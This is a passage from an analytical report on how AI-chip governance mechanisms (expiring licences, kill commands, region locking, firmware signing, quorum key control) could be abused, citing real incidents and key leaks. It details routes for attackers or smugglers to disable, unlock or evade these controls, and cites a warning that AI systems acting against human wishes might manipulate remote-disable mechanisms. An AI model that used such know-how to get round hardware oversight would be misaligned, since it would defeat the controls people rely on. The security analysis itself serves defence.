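Recovery depended heavily on what the command had changed. The cars in Austin were undamaged and worked again once the dealership had regained control. Viasat's modems were also physically intact, and a factory reset would have fixed them, but the company could not restore all of them remotely and decided that sending out new ones was most efficient. The routers needed new hardware because, Lumen believes, the attacker had corrupted their firmware. Stryker had to rebuild its systems, and shipping delays meant that some patients' operations were rescheduled. MedTech Dive (2026) reports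 that the company had fully restored manufacturing, ordering and distribution by the time of a regulatory filing, which MassDevice dates to 9 April. Stryker told investors that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

An AI chip whose licence had expired would be like the cars, since a new licence would restart it. If an attacker had overwritten its firmware or keys, it would be more like the modems or routers, and someone might have to repair or replace it by hand. A designer could therefore limit the harm by letting remote commands change only what the owner or authoriser can later restore.

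### How far does the comparison hold?

As with these systems, a single organisation could use controls on AI chips to affect many devices from one place, the devices would act on any valid command or licence, and owners could not easily switch the controls off. Texas drivers could stop the horn by disconnecting the battery, but the car still would not start.

The three clearest cases all involved an active command, so they are better evidence about kill commands than about deadman's switches. A three-hour intrusion like the one reported at Stryker would not stop a chip whose licence was valid for several more days, as in Petrie's design. But a deadman's switch can also stop chips through an outage. If an authoriser could not issue licences for a month, every chip that depended on it would stop or slow down, whereas the dealership's customers could have kept driving if its website had gone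 down for that long.

An authoriser should also have much better security than a car dealership. In Austin, one password was enough to immobilise the cars. An authoriser could keep its keys in specialised hardware and require several people to sign each licence, and none of the five cases involved a system protected in that way. But an authoriser would still need staff, office computers and a procedure for deciding who receives a licence, and an intruder might attack any of these without touching the keys. The attackers commanded Viasat's modems from a network segment that the company itself described as trusted.

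Physical repairs might go faster for AI chips. Viasat's modems and the provider's routers were in thousands of separate homes and businesses, while a data centre may have thousands of chips in one building with technicians on site. Replacement would be harder, because an AI chip costs far more than a modem and a foreign buyer may need an export licence for a new one.

The attackers' motives may differ too. The accounts of these five incidents mention no ransom demand. Stryker ruled out ransomware, and Viasat believed its attackers wanted to interrupt service. The incidents give reason to worry about sabotage and revenge, but little evidence about extortion and none about commercial rivals. AI chips would be a more valuable target than a hundred second-hand cars. That should attract more capable attackers and persuade defenders to spend more, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

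Finally, the comparison applies only to mechanisms that can disable a chip, not to those that merely report on it.

### Why the incidents give no probability

All five incidents became known because something went wrong. Estimating the probability of abuse from them would require knowing how many comparable systems exist, how long each has operated and how many were never abused. There is no such count, and the estimate would depend heavily on it.

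Suppose, for illustration, that these were the only five incidents and that 100 comparable systems had each run for ten years. Five incidents in 1,000 system-years would mean a 0.5% chance of abuse per system per year, or roughly 5% over ten years for an authoriser with average risk. If there had been 10,000 such systems, the chance would be 0.005% per year, or roughly 0.05% over ten years.

Even defining a "system" is difficult. Several dealers used the same immobiliser service as Texas Auto Center, so one could count the service once or count each dealership separately. Italy's 30 million smart meters, which have no reported attack, could likewise count as one system or as 30 million. The number of incidents is also too low by an unknown amount, because companies do not always disclose intrusions and may not notice quiet ones. CISA's listing of the AMI flaw implies at least one attack whose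 victim nobody has publicly named.

Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to AI chips, because it would come mostly from ordinary commercial systems, many of which offer little to attract a state or a well-funded gang. A national authoriser might be the only one of its kind, and a large share of a country's AI computing might depend on it.

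## How could an attacker shut down chips that belong to someone else?

An attacker who broke into an authoriser could stop other people's chips only if the chips' design allowed it. A stolen signing key would let the thief halt a data centre under one design, but only obtain free licences under another. Petrie's 2025 off-switch, which Ansari considers the most detailed design of its kind, shows where an attacker could interfere.

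### How a licence keeps a chip running

Petrie calls the thousands of small circuits spread across each chip security blocks. Each one controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as an addition or a switch that routes data, and renews its permission in four steps:

1. The block generates a random one-time number, 128 bits long, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the owner's network.
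2. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks that the licence matches its number and that the signature matches a public key built permanently into the circuit.
4. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs, and stops its piece of logic when the allowance reaches zero.

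The one-time number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

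Petrie wants nobody to be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, but having thousands of them does not help with this. To unlock a chip, an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding logic, but a saboteur needs to stop only a few, because a chip with a few faulty parts gives wrong results. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use and expects designers to manage this risk as they do for a chip's other components.

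Petrie sets lower security requirements for the circuitry that carries the one-time numbers out and the licences in, because tampering with it cannot produce a valid licence. But anyone who controls that circuitry can keep valid licences from reaching the blocks, so an honest owner needs it to be secure too.

### What a stolen key can do

In Petrie's deadman's switch, a licence can only add to a chip's allowance, so a stolen key would unlock smuggled chips but not stop an honest owner's. If the chips instead obeyed a kill command, a thief with the key that signs it could stop every chip the command reached.

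| What the attacker does | Effect under a deadman's switch | Effect under a kill command |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the authority's signing key | Can issue unlimited licences, but cannot stop chips | Can stop any chip the command reaches |
| Destroys every copy of the key | Chips stop as their allowances run out | Chips keep running; the authority can no longer stop them |
| Cuts the connection to the authority | Chips stop if the outage outlasts their allowances | Chips keep running; commands do not arrive |
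| Alters the authority's records | Chosen owners' renewals fail | The authority may send commands to the wrong chips |
| Gets chips to accept malicious firmware | Can stop chips | Can stop chips |

Designers still have to make sure a licence cannot act as a kill command by accident. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an earlier system that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update. In that system, chips reject licences with a negative allowance. To prevent reuse, they also reject any licence whose serial number is not higher than the last one used.

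The numbering rule creates a weakness that the 2024 paper does not discuss. If a thief with the regulator's key got a licence with a very high number onto a chip, the chip would reject the regulator's genuine licences until their numbers exceeded that one. Designers could limit the damage by capping how far the number may jump. The 2025 design avoids the problem by using random numbers.

The main advantage of a kill command is speed, because the authority does not have to wait for a licence to expire. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that expiring licences are the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner can block a message that tells a chip to stop. Smugglers, the intended targets, would disconnect their chips and never receive the command. An honest cloud company would stay connected, so an attacker's forged command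 would reach its chips.

Kill commands work better when whoever sends them controls the surrounding system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single AI agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agents need. A distant authority lacks that control over an AI chip, because the chip's owner controls its power and network connection.

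In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even AI systems acting against human wishes, could manipulate a remote-disable mechanism. They say this could cause large financial losses and in some cases endanger people, and they cite Anderson and Fuloria's smart-meter paper on the security risk. They would limit remote enforcement, if anyone uses it at all, to situations where a fast response is especially valuable.

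### Cutting off the supply of licences

To shut down chips that have a deadman's switch, an attacker has to keep valid licences from reaching them. Blocking one company's network connection stops that company's renewals, while disabling the authoriser's servers stops everyone's. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that a regulator should approve licences and chipmakers should distribute them from their existing servers. This would keep chipmakers from approving licences by mistake, but it would give attackers another set of servers to target.

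An attacker might be able to shut down chips without breaking in, by flooding the authoriser's servers with junk traffic to make them unreachable. The flood would have to continue until the chips' licences ran out. A short flood would be enough if licences lasted only a few hours, but week-long licences would give the authoriser days to filter out the traffic or move to other servers.

The number of licences could also be a weakness. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An attacker could create a backlog just by slowing the signing system. People could not review each licence, so software would have to sign automatically for every chip on an approved list.

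An attacker who could change that list might remove one company's chips, and the authoriser's software would then refuse to renew their licences. An attacker might also achieve this without any intrusion, by giving the authoriser false grounds for a refusal. The authoriser could quickly undo a change to the list once someone noticed it, provided it kept backups and a log of changes that the intruder could not edit.

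Destroying the signing keys would do more lasting damage. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is permanently built into the circuit, so the authoriser cannot replace a lost private key with a new one. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so losing one key would affect only one batch.

The 2024 design is easier to repair, because the regulator's public key is in the firmware and the chipmaker could replace it through an update. But anyone else who could sign firmware could also replace the key.

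Petrie also suggests including some blocks that use a secret shared with the authoriser, in case a quantum computer breaks the usual signatures. The authoriser would have to store all of these secrets. If an attacker erased every copy, those blocks would stop, and the chip would fail even if its other blocks still had valid licences. Using several kinds of block makes a chip harder to unlock but gives a saboteur more ways to stop it.

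An attacker needs even less access to abuse region locking. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmark servers could disable a chip by not answering its queries. An outsider could do the same without any key by delaying the answers until the chip seemed too far from the servers.

To limit abuse by the landmarks' operators, Petrie and colleagues suggest making the queries anonymous and having chips accept landmarks from several states. They concede that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous queries. Neither measure would help if the attacker controlled the owner's internet connection and could delay traffic to every landmark.

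### A week without renewals

Suppose 10,000 chips run constantly and each can hold up to seven days' allowance. The authoriser tops up every chip once a day, with renewals spread evenly over the 24 hours. An attacker blocks all renewals. Chips that renewed just before the attack have seven days left, and chips that were about to renew have six. If the authoriser recovers within six days, no chip that has stayed switched on will stop.

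In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip that restarts during the outage stops working at once, because its allowance resets to zero and no new licence arrives. The table assumes that 1% of the chips still running restart each day, for example after a fault or for maintenance.

| Time since renewals stopped | Chips stopped, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 |
| 3 days | 297 |
| 5 days | 490 |
| 6 days | 585 |
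| 6½ days | About 5,300 |
| 7 days | 10,000 |

About 5% of the chips are down after five days, but a training job that uses all 10,000 could lose more than 5% of its work. Nearly all the other chips then fail within a single day, so an owner who judged the danger by the first five days would badly underestimate it.

The 1% rate is only an illustration, and chips often restart together. A power cut would reset every chip in the building. An attacker could also force restarts by exploiting a flaw in the servers' management controllers, like the one in AMI's firmware. Forcing restarts while also attacking the authoriser would stop the chips immediately instead of after six days, but the attacker would need separate access to the owner's machines, and only that owner would be affected.

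An owner who knows about the outage can postpone maintenance and avoid restarting machines. The authoriser should therefore announce a failure quickly, even before it knows the cause.

### Keeping chips running, and what it costs

Longer licences would give the authoriser more time to recover. If chips held 30 days' allowance and renewed it daily, they could run for at least 29 days without the authoriser, as long as nobody restarted them.

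But an owner who breaks the rules can also keep running for longer. Suppose that an H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. After the authoriser withdrew permission, 10,000 of these chips could still perform about 2.4×10²⁴ operations if the allowance lasted seven days, or about 10²⁵ if it lasted thirty. A thirty-day allowance would therefore be enough for a large training run, since 10²⁵ operations is the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties.

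Longer licences would do little to help someone who stole the chips, because unplugging them to move them would set their allowances to zero. Adding a kill command that could cancel long licences early would bring back the danger of forged commands.

Storing spare licences would solve the restart problem. Petrie's 2024 design allows this because each licence names a chip and carries a serial number instead of a response to a random number. After a restart, the chip loses the rest of its current licence and loads the next one. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. With four spares, a chip could run for at least another 27 days if nobody restarted it.

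But an owner who expected to lose permission could stockpile licences too. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A strict version of that rule would also prevent honest owners from keeping many spares for an emergency.

An attacker could also disable a chip that uses the 2024 design by forcing it to restart repeatedly. The chip needs tamper-resistant memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds of records. If a chip had room for 100 and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days. Each restart would waste the rest of a licence, so 100 forced restarts could use up the chip's lifetime supply. The chip would then stay off unless the manufacturer changed how the licensing system worked.

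Petrie's emergency deliveries, by satellite or by hand, would not require longer licences, and the amount of data is manageable. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and each block sent a 16-byte number, the requests from 10,000 chips would total 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

In the 2025 design, a courier would have to make a round trip, because the authoriser cannot sign a licence until it has the block's number. If a chip restarted while the courier was travelling, its new licence would be useless. This method would work better for extending the licences of chips still running than for reviving those that had stopped. It could also weaken enforcement if the authoriser relaxed its identity checks during an emergency, since a smuggler could pretend to be a stranded customer.

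Chips that were slowed rather than shut down would still be of some use to their owner. Under RAND's offline licensing scheme, unlicensed chips would run at 1% of normal speed, so 10,000 of them would do the work of 100. If the limit slowed only calculation, and not memory or network connections, the owner could still save the state of a training run and check the machines. But an hour's training would take more than four days, so an extortionist would have nearly as much leverage as with a full shutdown.

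The 1% limit would weaken enforcement only slightly. At the training speed assumed above, 10,000 unlicensed chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the limit were 10%, they would need only about 290 days, which a patient smuggler might accept.

If chips had computing quotas, an attacker could also shut them down or slow them by using up the quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a central authority set quotas for the number of operations, and that chips shut down or slow severely when they reach them. An intruder with an ordinary user account on the cluster could run worthless work until the quota was used up, without touching the licensing system.

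Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing some work to run at full speed even without a licence. This could include work on clusters too small to be dangerous, or running specific AI models that authorities had approved as safe. A cloud company that only ran approved models could then keep serving its customers if an attacker disabled the authoriser, but a company training new models on a large cluster would not be protected.

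These exceptions would be hard to withdraw. Petrie and colleagues explain that nobody could reliably force owners to update the basic rules, so a loophole might stay open as long as the chips lasted. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later.

The most generous option is to let chips keep running whenever they cannot reach the authoriser. This would protect owners from almost any outage, but it would defeat the purpose of the deadman's switch. A chip cannot distinguish an attack on the authoriser from an owner pulling out the network cable, so smugglers could keep their chips running by disconnecting them from the network.

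A second authoriser would be a safer way to cover an outage. If chips accepted a licence from either authoriser, an attacker would have to disable both to stop the chips, but a smuggler would need to deceive or bribe only one. Requiring both signatures would make illegal unlocking harder, but an attacker could then stop the chips by disabling either authoriser. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for systems that need several parties' approval.

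### Malicious firmware and false alarms

Malicious firmware could stop chips under any of these designs, but the attacker would have to get the chip to accept it. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions a stolen firmware-signing key and an employee who inserts a flaw or produces a modified version, both as ways to escape licensing. A saboteur could use the same access to stop chips.

The effect would depend on what the firmware could change. In the 2024 design, firmware could replace the regulator's public key, and the chip would then reject genuine licences. Anderson and Fuloria's worst case for smart meters involved the same kind of lockout. In the 2025 design, firmware could not alter the keys built into the security blocks, but it might stop passing licences to those blocks.

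FlexHEG, the guarantee-processor design, would require several parties to approve an update. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. A single malicious update might therefore lock out the parties who were meant to control the system.

Compulsory updates would make malicious firmware spread faster. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module that would block any chip without up-to-date firmware. Owners would have to install security fixes, but they could not hold back an update they distrusted. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between required updates, which the authorities could shorten or lengthen.

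That interval would strongly affect the damage. If deadlines were spread evenly over 90 days and every owner waited until the last moment, a malicious update would reach about 1.1% of chips a day. If someone discovered it after a week, it would have reached about 8% of chips, whereas with a one-day deadline it would have reached all of them. But a 90-day interval would weaken enforcement, because owners could exploit a known flaw for up to three months before they had to install the fix.

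Recovery could also be difficult. Chips that support rollback protection block older firmware so that owners cannot reinstall a version with known flaws. After an attack, the manufacturer might therefore have to write and sign a new version instead of restoring the last good one. If the malicious firmware also blocked updates, the chips would have to be repaired by hand.

Some defences against tampering could themselves stop a chip. Petrie suggests circuits that would reset the usage allowance if they detected an attempt to disturb the chip's voltage. FlexHEG's secure enclosure could permanently disable the chip. A technician with a grudge could trigger either defence, and a fault in the power supply might trigger the reset.

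Petrie and Aarne's design goals include keeping false alarms rare. Less sensitive detectors would make this easier, but they would also be easier to evade. To prevent remote abuse, Petrie and colleagues would keep FlexHEG's tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor. An attacker would then have to reach the enclosures in person and set them off one by one.

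## Who should hold the keys, and how can they be protected?

Every chip in a product line has to recognise the same signatures, so a chipmaker can sign firmware for a million chips with one key, and an authoriser can license them all with another. Attestation concentrates risk too, even though each chip signs reports with its own key, because somebody has to vouch for those keys. NVIDIA does so with certificates that trace back to the company. A thief who copied the key behind the certificates could make invented chips look genuine without having to open a real one.

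| Key | Likely holder | If a thief copies it | If every copy is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | Authoriser | The thief can license smuggled chips | Chips stop when their allowances run out |
| Firmware-signing key | Chipmaker | The thief can change what chips do | Owners get no more security fixes |
| Key behind the attestation certificates | Chipmaker | Invented chips pass as genuine | New chips cannot get certificates |

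### The NVIDIA and MSI leaks

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. Threatpost reports that the group took a terabyte of data, including hardware schematics, firmware, drivers and scrambled passwords for more than 71,000 employees. Lapsus$ threatened to sell or publish the files unless NVIDIA removed a limiter from its RTX 30-series graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. The limiter slowed a card whenever its driver detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA had added it in 2021 because miners were hoarding cards during a shortage. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* reports that Lapsus$ later also demanded that NVIDIA publish its drivers' source code.

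The mining limiter resembled a governance mechanism, since NVIDIA used it to enforce a rule about what owners did with their own GPUs. Lapsus$ wanted the limiter removed, and nobody is known to have used it against the cards' owners. But because NVIDIA controlled the limiter, the group could try to extort the company into removing it. An authoriser could face the same kind of extortion from people who want its licences abolished.

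The dispute harmed people who had no part in it. Lapsus$ published about 20 gigabytes of the data, including two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Software companies use such certificates to prove that a program comes from them. Within days, criminals were using the stolen certificates to make backdoors and other hacking tools look like NVIDIA software, according to Dissent's *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (2022).

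Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applied its stricter rule on expired certificates only to those issued after 29 July 2015. Revoking the certificates (declaring them invalid) would not have fully solved the problem. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* notes that the Windows driver check ignored revocation as well as expiry. Newer Windows 10 machines with Secure Boot enabled required a stricter type of certificate, so the danger was mainly to older systems.

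These certificates were for signing Windows drivers and programs, not the firmware that a GPU loads. But a leak from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, exposed firmware keys in spring 2023. A ransomware group claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and began publishing it when nobody paid the $4 million ransom, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023).

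Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166 in the MSI data, though Dark Reading's figure for Boot Guard was 116. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware before the computer starts. The manufacturer permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the chipset.

Binarly, which sells tools for detecting leaked keys, examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it. But other researchers used the leaked keys to sign altered firmware and installed it on a real MSI device, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023). To install such firmware, an attacker would need administrator rights on the computer, and the firmware could remain even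 after the hard drive was replaced. Bud Broomhead, head of the security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading that the threat was relatively low because an attacker would have to go through several steps.

Binarly warned that revoking keys like these could take years or be impossible by design. Even where a device's maker could replace a bad key, it may have stopped issuing updates. In *PKFail* (2024), a response to another Binarly report, Intel said that all the Intel products listed in the report were no longer supported and would get no more fixes.

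### Keeping a key from being copied or lost

Intel disputed part of Binarly's account, telling Decipher that computer makers generate their own Boot Guard keys (*Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*). Intel also wrote that, to its knowledge, none of its own production signing keys had leaked. It said it keeps them in hardware security modules, which sign messages internally and never release the key. Binarly found that MSI stored its keys in its source code, so anyone who copied the code also got the keys.

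A hardware security module stops an intruder from copying the key, but someone who controls the computer connected to it can still make it sign things. The damage then depends on what the key is for. In Petrie's 2025 off-switch, each licence is tied to a fresh random number, so an intruder who loses access to the module can't make any more licences. But an intruder who gets one malicious firmware update signed needs no further access, because chips will accept that update until someone blocks the version. Chipmakers release firmware rarely enough, however, for people to inspect every signing request.

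Petrie also recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, which makes a small breach more likely but a total one extremely unlikely. Suppose there are a million chips, and each licence key has a 1% chance of being stolen during the chips' lifetime. With a single key, there is a 1% chance that the authoriser loses control of all million chips. With 100 keys for 10,000 chips each, and independent thefts, there is a 63% chance that at least one key is stolen, but only about a 2% chance that more than three are. The expected number of affected chips is 10,000 either way.

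The benefit disappears if the authoriser keeps all 100 keys in one place or reuses them. Binarly found the same firmware key in different MSI products.

Backups protect against the destruction of a key. If an authoriser keeps a key at three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction, the chance of losing every copy is one in a million. But a thief needs only one copy, so if each site also has a 1% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets the key rises from 1% to about 3%. Petrie would encrypt the backups, which helps as long as the authoriser stores the decryption key elsewhere and doesn't lose that too.

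A public log of signatures would help detect misuse. The chipmaker would publish a fingerprint of every firmware version it signed, and owners could check that they had received the same version as everyone else. This would make it hard for an attacker to send a malicious update to a single cloud company unnoticed. A thief with a copied key could skip the log, so chips would have to reject firmware without proof of a log entry. The log's operator would sign that proof with its own key, which would also need protection.

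A log can't easily show that something never happened. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a party approved an update, but proving that a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device holding its key. Logging licences would also raise a privacy problem, because rivals could estimate a company's computing power if the entries identified chips or their owners.

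### Quorum signing

Quorum signing divides control among several holders. Under a k-of-n rule, chips accept a signature only if at least k of the n holders took part. An attacker has to compromise k holders to forge a signature. Stopping n − k + 1 holders from signing blocks signatures, because only k − 1 remain. A higher k therefore makes forgery harder and blocking easier.

Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five holders, independently, and can make a compromised holder either sign or refuse. Under a 3-of-5 rule, forging and blocking both take three holders. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the chance of compromising at least three is:

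10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%.

A single holder would have a 5% chance of compromise, so the 3-of-5 rule reduces both risks by a factor of about 43. The table gives the results for the other rules. Its last two columns assume that the holders share a weakness.

| Rule | Holders needed to forge / block | Forgery, independent holders | Blocking, independent holders | Forgery, shared flaw | Blocking, shared flaw |
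|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 / 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 / 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 / 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 / 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 / 1 | 0.00003% | 23% | 1.0% | 19% |

If the key holders are independent, a 5-of-5 rule reduces the chance of forgery to about 3 in 10 million but gives an attacker a 23% chance of blocking signatures. That would be a poor rule for issuing licences, because a blocked signature could stop honest owners' chips from working.

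In the shared-flaw columns, each holder still has a 5% chance of compromise overall, but that now includes a 1% chance that a common flaw, such as a bug in the security module they all bought, exposes all five at once. This raises the risks under the 3-of-5 rule about ninefold, and the chance of forgery under the 5-of-5 rule from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 100. Adding holders barely helps if they share the flaw. Under a 5-of-9 rule, either risk would be about 0.003% if the holders were independent, but about 1% with the same 1% flaw.

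Companies that look independent may be using the same keys without realising it. Binarly found the same Boot Guard keys in products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's server business. Intel said some production systems used example keys from the reference code it gives to manufacturers, instead of keys the manufacturers had generated themselves. If key holders in a quorum made the same mistake, an attacker who stole one key might gain several votes.

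The list of approved chips could be another shared weakness. If all five holders' signing software relied on the same list, someone who altered it could make all five refuse a company's renewals without compromising any of their keys.

Using different suppliers would reduce the shared risk. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) even consider putting two security processors in each device, made to the same specification by rival blocs of countries. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in only one processor could not be used to bypass the chip's rules, but a fault or deliberate flaw in either one could disable the device.

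### Keys that nobody can replace

Petrie's 2025 design wires the public key into the hardware, so neither an intruder nor an authoriser that has lost control of its private key can change it. Petrie avoids the alternative of writing the key into one-time fuses after manufacture because someone might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

Fixed keys also give attackers more time. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of compromise every year and nobody notices. Over five years, each holder's risk grows to about 23%, and the chance that an attacker controls at least three holders grows from 0.12% after the first year to 8%. If the holders replaced their keys every year, making previously stolen keys useless, the five-year risk would be about 0.6%.

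The holders could get much of this benefit without changing the chip. In a threshold signature scheme, the chip stores one public key and each holder has a share of the private key. The holders can regularly replace their shares with new ones that match the same public key, and a thief with fewer than k of the old shares can't combine them with the new ones. Once a thief has k shares from the same period, replacing them no longer helps, and the thief can license any chip built with that public key.

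The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, takes the opposite approach. Its *Secure Boot* document requires manufacturers to make signature-checking keys revocable or replaceable, and to allow a complete transfer of control, for example by letting a customer invalidate the supplier's keys and install its own. This would protect an honest owner from a thief who had the supplier's key. But if an off-switch worked this way, any owner could remove the authoriser.

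Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes a compromise for devices without network access. The manufacturer builds in several public keys and a table of which ones are no longer valid. If someone steals one key, the device can reject it and rely on the others. Nobody can add more keys later, so a device with four keys allows only three replacements.

Spare keys in Petrie's blocks would protect owners better than they would protect the licensing system. If an attacker destroyed every copy of one private key, the authoriser could sign with the next, and the chips would keep running. After a theft, however, every block would need to record permanently that the stolen key was invalid. Petrie notes that writing to one-time fuses depends on an external high-voltage source that an attacker might disable. A smuggler running chips on stolen licences could disable that source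 or withhold the revocation message.

Revocation needs protection, because someone who could revoke every key could disable the chips. Network Computing advises that revocation should not rely on a key that may be compromised. An authoriser could authorise revocations with a separate key stored offline, and designers could prevent chips from revoking their last valid key.

### Who approves new rules?

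FlexHEG's designers want the rules on a chip to be replaceable, so their main problem is deciding who may approve a change. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor compute a fingerprint of each update, count the valid signatures from different parties on its list of approved signers, and accept the update once the count reaches a set number. Replacing the whole system might require a larger majority than changing a setting within agreed limits.

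An update could also change the number of signatures required (k) or the list of parties who can sign, so these changes should need at least as many signatures as any other update. A waiting period would give the other key holders a chance to object before a malicious change locked them out.

Aarne and Petrie develop a version for international agreements, in which a small group of major states would all have to sign any new rule. Because chips would lock when their current rules expired, any one state could stop every chip by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the states extend the existing rules.

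The extension makes it much harder for an attacker to lock owners' chips. With five states and the independent 5% risk used above, an attacker would have a 3 in 10 million chance of imposing a malicious rule and a 23% chance of blocking a new one. But blocking a new rule would leave the old one in force, so to lock the chips the attacker would also have to block the extension. That would take three states, and the chance of it happening is about 0.12%. A group of three states would be easier to disrupt, because any two could block an extension.

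Requiring unanimity is riskier for security fixes. An attacker who found a flaw in the rules and had compromised one state's key holder could block the repair and keep exploiting it. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a state secretly learns to escape the rules and then vetoes any change to them.

If extending a set of rules took only a few signatures, some states might also agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

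Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating licence. This 1-of-n rule would protect owners well against a shutdown, but it would make it easier for smugglers to get licences, as a second authoriser would.

Ansari gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest feasibility rating, "speculative", and reports that no prototype exists. The unsolved problems Ansari lists are key management, the choice of signatories, the delay that approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. Counting the signatures is comparatively easy, and Petrie and Aarne set out the check in about thirty lines of code.

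Choosing key holders is partly a technical problem, because they have to understand what they are signing. A regulator that can't inspect a chipmaker's firmware can confirm only that the chipmaker sent it. If the other holders in a 3-of-5 group signed on that basis, an intruder at the chipmaker would not have to compromise anyone else, and the risk of forgery would go back up to 5%, the same as with a single holder. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG to be open source, which would let each holder compile the code independently and check that the result matched the file it was asked to sign.

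## Could governance hardware expose protected models and other secrets?

A mechanism that checks what an AI chip is doing needs some information about the work, and developers keep much of that work secret. Their most valuable secret is usually the model weights. A thief might get the weights from a guarantee processor that reads the chip's data, from copies saved for auditors, or by tricking a service that sends decryption keys to any machine with a valid attestation. Chip registries and location records contain no weights, but thieves and saboteurs could use them to find the chips.

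### What a guarantee processor can read

The risk from a guarantee processor depends mostly on which data its designers let it read. Petrie and Aarne list the main options. The last column of the table below adds what a thief who took control of the processor might learn under each option.

| Data source | Use in checking rules | What a thief might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's memory | Testing claims about a model's design; saving snapshots for audit | Weights, training data, users' prompts |
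| Instructions sent to the chip | Working out what kind of job is running | Details of the model's design and training method |
| Traffic between chips | Seeing how a large job fits together | Weights or training updates in transit; the cluster's layout |
| Performance counters | Counting operations | The size and timing of training runs |
| Power use | Recognising types of work | The timing and rough scale of training runs |

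Designers could prevent governance hardware from accessing model weights by limiting it to power readings, which an existing FlexHEG prototype uses. But Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A regulator who wanted proof of how a developer trained a model would need more revealing data.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the interlock, is among the most revealing, because all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. They suggest building it into the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. A modern card can carry 100 gigabytes a second, so a terabyte of weights could pass through in ten seconds. The card can also read the chip's memory directly, so a thief would not have to wait for the weights to pass through it.

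One compromised guarantee processor might hold only part of a large model, because developers split such models across many chips. A terabyte of weights spread evenly over eight chips would put 125 gigabytes on each. But all eight guarantee processors would probably run the same firmware, so an exploit that worked on one would work on the others.

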